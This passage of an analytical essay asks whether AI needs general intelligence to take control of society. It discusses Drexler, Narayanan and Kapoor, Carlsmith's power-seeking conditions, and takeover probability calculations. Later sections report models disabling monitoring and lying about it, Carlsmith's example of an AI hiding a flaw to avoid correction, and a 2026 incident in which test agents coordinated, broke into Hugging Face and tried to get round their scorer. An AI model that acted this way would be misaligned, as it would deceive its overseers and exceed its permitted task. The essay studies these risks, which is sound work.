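Drexler considers such a collection a general intelligence. In a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He avoided the usual term because people who say AGI generally mean an agent. The collection would also fit Legg and Hutter's definition if we treat it as one agent, since it could achieve goals in a very wide range of environments. But someone who thinks of intelligence as belonging to a single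 mind, with its own memory and aims, would say that the collection as a whole is not intelligent.

Whether AI needs general intelligence to replace people throughout society depends on whether a collection of limited programs counts as AGI. If it does, the popular assumption that general intelligence is needed is right on this point. If AGI has to be one machine, the assumption is wrong, because 1,000 limited programs would be enough. Counting the collection as AGI seems more useful, because employers and governments care whether the work gets done. It also means that AGI could arrive gradually, without any single machine that looks like AGI.

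A collection of limited systems would need more than fixed programs to control society. People can learn new kinds of jobs that fixed programs can't do, so they would keep some bargaining power as long as the economy kept producing new work. Drexler's AI services could close that gap because some of them build other services, and most of the collection's generality comes from this ability. General-purpose models have arrived sooner than his account suggested, and companies now give copies of the same model many different limited jobs.

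Drexler does not expect people to lose control. He grants that competition will push them to let AI make fast, tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, but he sees little pressure to hand over strategic ones. A system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also make strategic decisions slowly, in advance, and still act quickly later. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the plans allow for an immediate response.

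This is a good reply to the claim that competition must eventually remove people from every decision, but it is less reassuring about how much their choices would matter. Someone who picks from a menu has given some power to whoever wrote it, as the RAND model of agenda control illustrates. Drexler himself warns that when AI advisers compete for customers, the market may favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them. He also expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, but that does little to help the people below them.

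### The case that people stay in charge

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case against this possibility. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society, but slowly and with people in control.

The essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability from power. A program might be able to design a bridge, but it can't build one without money, permits, steel and a contractor. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the essay uses this distinction to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. The newsletter of the same name, which develops the essay, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

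In AI as Normal Technology's July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan uses the history of electricity to explain why AI adoption is slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. They took about 40 years to work out that small motors let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, and then to change how they trained and hired workers. He thinks this kind of reorganization has hardly begun with AI, even in software engineering.

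He also argues that speeding up one part of a job doesn't speed up the rest. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The remainder is deciding what to build, then checking it, delivering it and answering for it. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job gets faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding is a third of an engineer's work (*f* = 1/3) and AI makes it 10 times faster (*s* = 10), the engineer gets through only about 1.4 times as much work. Even if coding took no time, the figure would be 1.5. But if AI could also plan and check the work, raising *f* to 0.95 with the same *s*, it would be about 6.9. A narrow system can raise *s* greatly and still leave people with most of the job, whereas more general ability raises *f*, which does far more to make people unnecessary.

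Narayanan's team has also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely automate those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes problems, and running without people.

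If he is right, the systems that make high-stakes decisions by themselves will mostly be narrow ones. That fits the evidence quite well. Australia's home-care algorithm makes high-stakes decisions automatically, but it can only assign funding and priority levels. The rule is a reason to worry less about a general machine taking over society, but it offers much less reassurance to someone whose care depends on a formula.

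### Whether slow adoption is safe

Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. This is probably true of the operator, but one crane can replace 50 labourers with shovels. Those labourers don't control the crane, and unless they find other work, they lose whatever influence they had from being needed.

Narayanan thinks jobs usually survive automation, because making something cheaper increases demand for it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and for a time employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has also grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted ten years ago that AI would soon replace them. Narayanan still expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely, as quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. People would keep the work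 that nobody can specify, such as deciding what to do next.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In May 2026, *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan) cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI. In November, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers behind that figure named AI only as a possible cause. Neither set of figures looks like evidence that the economy has stopped needing people.

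Recent results challenge some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI capability. They doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the two were statistically tied by summer 2026. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't clearly refute the predictions, because AI only tied the forecasters and giving to charity isn't exactly acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that their framework depends on slow adoption,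 not on weak AI.

Slow adoption doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, however, because their scenario is slow too. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies. AI might learn to manage a factory, for example, which electricity could not do. Slow adoption does provide time to notice problems and pass laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their hope in that.

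Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, so they are arguing partly that people can keep control if they do the necessary work. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene. The two groups disagree about whether people will intervene when delegating more to AI would make them richer, and whether people will remain necessary if they don't intervene. Narayanan limits his claim to a world without a discontinuity, such as AI that greatly improves itself.

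### Has anyone ever controlled society?

Milton Mueller, who writes about technology policy for the Internet Governance Project, thinks people who fear losing control misunderstand what control is in a society. He distinguishes three kinds. The first is a person or machine controlling its own behaviour to achieve a purpose, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a target. The second is the coordination of large numbers of people by prices, laws and languages, without anyone directing it. The third is people acting together through public policy to change results they dislike.

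On this view, nobody has ever directly controlled the economy, so AI can't take that control away, and AI is only the latest addition to a kind of coordination that is centuries old. Mueller agrees with Samuel that machines get their aims from people, and adds that only living things can have values of their own. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, we should look for the humans who built and deployed it.

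He is right that nobody has ever controlled the economy, so people can't lose control of it in that sense. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone did. They argue that the economy has served people as well as it has because it depended on them. Their argument also doesn't require machines to have values, since the bottle factory in Wiener's example had none and still ruined its owner.

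The two sides come closest to agreeing about AI's dependence on people. Mueller is confident partly because AI relies on people for electricity, materials and maintenance, and has an off switch. Kulveit and colleagues agree that being needed gives people power, but they worry about a future in which machines do the maintenance too. Mueller's third kind of control also requires enough people to object to a result and political institutions that let them act, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both to weaken.

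In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions. Their criticism seems fair, though it mostly doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, in which institutions keep functioning but stop serving people.

### Separate systems and shared mistakes

A pricing program, a news feed and a benefits formula have no information about each other and don't coordinate, which is a good reason to doubt that narrow systems could jointly take over anything. Their effects could still add up, because their owners may respond to the same incentives. The simulated pricing programs kept prices high without exchanging messages, and two competing insurers can both drop human review without agreeing to do so.

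The lack of coordination also makes each system easier to remove. When the British government abandoned its exam algorithm, no other software interfered. People can deal with narrow systems one at a time, as long as they notice the problem and still have another way to do the work.

Separate systems may also make different mistakes, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if all five buy the same program and it treats an applicant the same way each time, the chance is one in ten, even though each employer is as accurate as before.

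Often the systems will be neither identical nor independent. Let *e* be the error rate, *n* the number of employers and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. In a simple model, all the employers share one verdict in a fraction ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest, so the chance that all of them wrongly reject her is

$$\rho e + (1-\rho)e^n$$

If five employers each have a 10% error rate and the correlation between their mistakes is only 0.3, the chance that all five misjudge the same applicant is about 3%. That is 3,000 times what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

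Computer scientists call widespread reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg discussed it in *AI's Models of the World, and Ours* (2025). In 2021, he and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all adopt the same ranking algorithm can end up with worse hires overall than if each had used a less accurate method of its own. Buying systems from different suppliers may not help much. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies built them.

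Shared mistakes matter more when the system is general. If every bank uses the same flawed credit formula, a refused customer can still take her case to a lawyer, a journalist or a court. But if the lawyer, the journalist and the court clerk consult the same language model as the bank, the mistake that led the bank to refuse her may also convince them that the refusal was correct. An advantage of a shared system is that its maker can correct it everywhere at once, though somebody has to prove the mistake first, as the sub-postmasters had to with Horizon.

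Elections, courts and markets correct some mistakes, including those of Robodebt and Horizon, but they work less well when the harm is hard to see. Voters can't punish a government for a benefits formula they have never heard of, and drivers don't leave a petrol station when they can't see that its software no longer sets competitive prices. Still, people run these institutions and can use them against any particular narrow system, so such systems seem unlikely to take control of a whole society by themselves. But they could leave many people worse off for years and help a small group of rulers ignore everyone else.

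### Telling drift from ordinary delegation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest many measurements. For the economy, they propose AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would count how much popular content AI creates and how many people have close relationships with AI. For government, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts and policymaking, and how complicated laws have become, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand. They would also look for effects that pass from one area to another, such as AI-assisted lobbying.

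Most of these figures measure how much people have delegated, not how much control they have lost. Suppose two town councils each let software settle 90% of planning decisions, and residents of both towns vote for 10 more hectares of parkland. The first town gets 8 hectares and the second gets 1. Both towns have delegated the same share of decisions, but the second town's software mostly fails to carry out the residents' wishes.

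A better test of drift would therefore measure how much results change when people want something different, and whether they change less as AI takes over more of the work. It would also be useful to know how many of a system's mistakes people correct, and how long they take to replace a system they no longer want. An organisation could investigate this by occasionally running without its software for a week.

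Researchers would need a baseline from before AI, and even then governments may have responded only weakly to what most people wanted. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that the preferences of average citizens had little independent effect on what the government did. Others dispute this, partly because rich and middle-class Americans usually want the same policies. If Gilens and Page are right, the claim that states broadly give people what they want needs qualifying, and a weak response today would not by itself be evidence that AI had reduced the public's influence.

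As of late 2026, economists have estimated how pricing software affects petrol stations' margins, and Sharma and colleagues have counted conversations in which people let a chatbot make personal decisions for them. Figures on white-collar jobs may show an early fall in the need for human work. But these figures come from different settings and measure different things, and none measures whether institutions respond less to people where AI does more, so they neither establish nor rule out that society is drifting toward control by AI systems.

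Australia's home-care program would be a reasonable place to start, because the government knows when its assessors lost the power to override the algorithm. It could compare how often older people's objections changed the result before and after that date.

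## What a system needs to take control against human wishes

If the Australian government gave its home-care assessors their override back, the algorithm would not prevent it. Pricing programs and social media feeds also direct things only while their owners keep them running. A system that took control against human wishes would have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and the belief that AI needs general intelligence is most plausible for that kind of system.

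### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes three properties that together would make an AI system a possible threat of this kind.

The first requirement is what he calls advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It doesn't have to excel at all of them.

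The second requirement is agentic planning, which means making plans using a model of the world and carrying them out in pursuit of an objective. A person does this when they plan a trip to San Francisco and then go there, but a program that writes a business plan only because someone asked for one does not.

The third is strategic awareness, which means the system's model of the world is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plans ahead, but its model covers only the Go board, so it can't consider what would happen if someone unplugged it.

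Most of the software that already directs people's lives has none of these properties. Compare a tax office's rule that adds points for unusual deductions and picks the highest-scoring returns for audit, a pricing program of the kind that Calvano and colleagues simulated, and an AI agent built on a leading language model:

| | Tax-scoring rule | Pricing program | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
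| Advanced capability | No. It adds up points | No. It sets one price, however well | Partly. It beats experts at some tasks, such as persuading people to donate |
| Agentic planning | No | No. It looks up the price that has paid best | Yes |
| Strategic awareness | No | No. It stores only recent prices and estimated profits | Partly. It can reason about oversight, but researchers dispute how well it understands its own situation |

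The pricing program gives up profit now for more later, but it does this without planning, because it has no model of the market in which to test a price before charging it.

Carlsmith says his conditions don't require AGI. He set them low on purpose, so a system could meet all three and still be fairly harmless. He knows of no level of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts there is one.

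### Why such a system might seek power

Carlsmith builds on Russell's point that self-preservation and resources help with almost any task. A planner with strategic awareness can infer this, so almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns. A flaw in its objective makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This is bad for town B, but engineers can fix the flaw. Suppose the system also meets the three conditions. It may work out that engineers who find the flaw will change its objective, and that town A will then get less electricity. Hiding the flaw would therefore serve its current objective, and so would taking over more computers to improve its calculations.

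OpenAI saw a very simple version of this when it trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps that were of little use to them because the seekers could have used them to get in. Carlsmith notes that it's unclear how much planning these players did.

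Many intelligent people don't want to dominate anyone, which seems to count against the argument. Carlsmith replies that their restraint depends partly on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The example is less convincing if the cheque belongs to someone else, since many people would leave it alone.

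Developers might be able to train AI systems to have the same restraint. Carlsmith accepts this, and says the link between planning and power-seeking needs testing because it doesn't follow from the definitions. He worries that training acts on the behaviour people can see. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

In 2021 he estimated a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 5% chance that they would permanently disempower nearly everyone by then. Together, these figures imply about an 8% chance that they would disempower nearly everyone if they do become possible and affordable. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate of disempowerment from about 5% to more than 10%. He calls his estimate subjective and highly unstable.

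### Why one skill may not be enough

An AI system that was better than anyone at breaking into computers, but not much good at anything else, could take over a bank's network. The bank would disconnect the network and restore its records from backups. Staff would telephone customers, the government would stop transfers, and the police would look for the machines running the system. Most of these responses have little to do with hacking, so skill at hacking wouldn't defeat them.

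The best argument that taking control requires breadth is that a system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists abilities that a system might need, including planning, deceiving people, predicting what people believe, persuading them, evading monitoring and copying itself.

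A small calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose that a system has to get past *n* obstacles and that its chance of getting past obstacle *i* is *p*ᵢ. If the obstacles are independent, its chance of getting past all of them is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose that to take control, a system must do five things: break into computers, hide the intrusion, obtain money and hardware, win people's cooperation, and survive attempts to shut it down. A specialist with a 95% chance at the first and a 20% chance at each of the others would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.15%. A generalist with a 70% chance at each would succeed about 17% of the time, more than 100 times as often, despite being worse at breaking into computers.

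### Skill, helpers and copies

There are several ways round this argument, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

Great skill in one domain can remove obstacles in others. A system that is very good at breaking into computers might steal money and use other people's hardware, so it wouldn't need to be good at business. If its 95% chance applied to the first three obstacles instead of one, its overall chance would rise from 0.15% to about 3.4%. Carlsmith gives other examples of dangerous specialized systems, such as one that can swing elections or one that controls automated weapons.

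But some of these skills are better for destroying things than for running them. A system that only knew how to use weapons could take control away from people without gaining it, since control means reliably achieving one's goals. It would soon need electricity and spare parts, and it wouldn't know how to get them. Carlsmith's specialists also need broad knowledge, even if their skills are narrow. To have strategic awareness, a hacking system must understand what money is for, how institutions work and what people will do when they discover it.

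People can supply the abilities a system lacks. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, and some might volunteer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who become attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. If helpers raised the specialist's chance at each of its four weak points to 70%, it would succeed about 23% of the time. But helpers also reveal plans, change their minds and go to the police. And if the helpers chose the goal, they are the ones who have taken control, by using the system.

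In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort imagined catastrophes by who intends to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or no one. In one of their stories, rival countries program fleets of drones to retaliate for border violations, and each automatic response sets off a larger one until almost everybody is dead. These stories aren't evidence, but they show how a machine might need few desires of its own to cause a catastrophe if people are already hostile to one another.

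Many copies could make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.15% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{1000} \approx 0.78$$

This argument depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and people would be on their guard after the first few failures. Copies can still share information and divide up work much faster than people can, but identical copies don't add a new kind of skill. A group of different specialists would have the necessary breadth, but it would then be a general intelligence in the same sense as Drexler's collection of services.

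People can also remove obstacles for a system by giving it access in advance. A system that already manages a cloud company's servers doesn't have to break into them. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a system's permissions, and the importance of whatever it is connected to, as causes of risk separate from its abilities.

The breadth argument seems right that taking control requires many kinds of ability, but it is weaker if it depends on one machine having all of them.

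The ability a system needs also depends on the defences against it, which will include other AI systems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks spam, and he thinks countermeasures will keep up with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that the defence has to work every time. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says losing control would leave no second chance.

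Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that LeCun, Yampolskiy and many others made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. This may explain why new evidence about today's systems changes so few minds.

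### What tests had shown by early 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to enable loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. In laboratory tests, some models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Models that did such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

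In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of such tests in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The review covered 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system seek power. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

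They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. They gave the same rating to six properties: agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, exploiting flaws in a reward, and learning the wrong goal in training. The two studies of self-copying contradicted each other. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances.

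That last result is hard to reconcile with the February report, which says that models now regularly recognise when they are taking a test. Uuk and colleagues object that a model may just remember a published test from its training data. They are right that memory isn't self-knowledge, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is a problem for testers either way. More lenient scoring would also have reversed the verdict on this property.

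The studies of agency mostly measured programming and other technical work. Uuk and colleagues point out that success at these tasks doesn't show that a system could manipulate people or run a research programme. They reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025, and even a perfect score by those systems would be little evidence of what the agents of late 2026 can do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

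In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete honestly. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

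This is close to what Carlsmith predicted, because another company's systems were useful to the agents only as a means to a good score. It is also better evidence than most of the studies in the October review. Their main weakness was that researchers had built artificial situations to bring out bad behaviour, whereas nobody at OpenAI was trying to cause this. Part of the February assessment now looks out of date, because the agents kept a joint project going for days.

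The incident also supports the argument about cooperating copies. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also shared the belief that the scoring included a check on how they had reached their answers, and put enormous effort into getting round it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

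The break-in is less clear evidence about whether a system needs general intelligence. The agents ran on general-purpose models, and they read documents, explained ideas to each other and assigned work, all of which probably drew on broad training. The break-in therefore doesn't show that a narrow hacking program could have done the same. But nobody has shown that these models match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, so getting past the limits on them apparently didn't require AGI.

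However, the agents did not have to hold out against people determined to stop them. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood, writes in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Mostly they were trying to fool an automated scorer. The agents did not have to win public support or keep any power they gained, so the incident barely tests the obstacles the breadth argument depends on. It also was not a loss of control in the strict sense, since OpenAI was able to investigate it and publish a report.

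The investigation covered only about a week of activity and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in reached. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and they warn that this AI was often unreliable. The break-in does fit a wider pattern, since METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

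One of the investigators calls the break-in a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and says it might be the last. Carlsmith had argued that a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so it may misbehave less in tests even if its aims are no better. A year without another such incident could therefore mean either that developers have solved the problem or that their systems have become better at judging when someone is watching.

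### Whether such a system would be AGI

Whether a system needs artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take control depends on how AGI is defined. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected AGI within two to three years.

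His co-founder Shane Legg, who defined intelligence with Marcus Hutter, also uses a lower standard he calls minimal AGI, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

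AI probably doesn't need to meet Hassabis's standard for AGI to take control. A system could plan well, understand what power would let it do, and outdo every human at hacking and persuasion, yet have no talent for physics. If a government waited for such a system to pass the 1911 test before acting, it would act too late.

By Legg's standard, the popular assumption is much closer to the truth. A system that can anticipate how banks, police and voters will respond, and keep a plan going despite those responses, already has most of the abilities of a typical person. But Bengio and colleagues noted in February that leading models could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A similar gap could keep such a system from qualifying as minimal AGI without making it much safer.

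Minimal AGI would not be enough for a takeover, since a typical person can't take over a country. But a million copies of an AI with a typical person's abilities, working together day and night, might be able to.

If both forecasts are right, AI will meet the higher standard only a year or two after the lower one. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will take over, and a system that could take control might never try.
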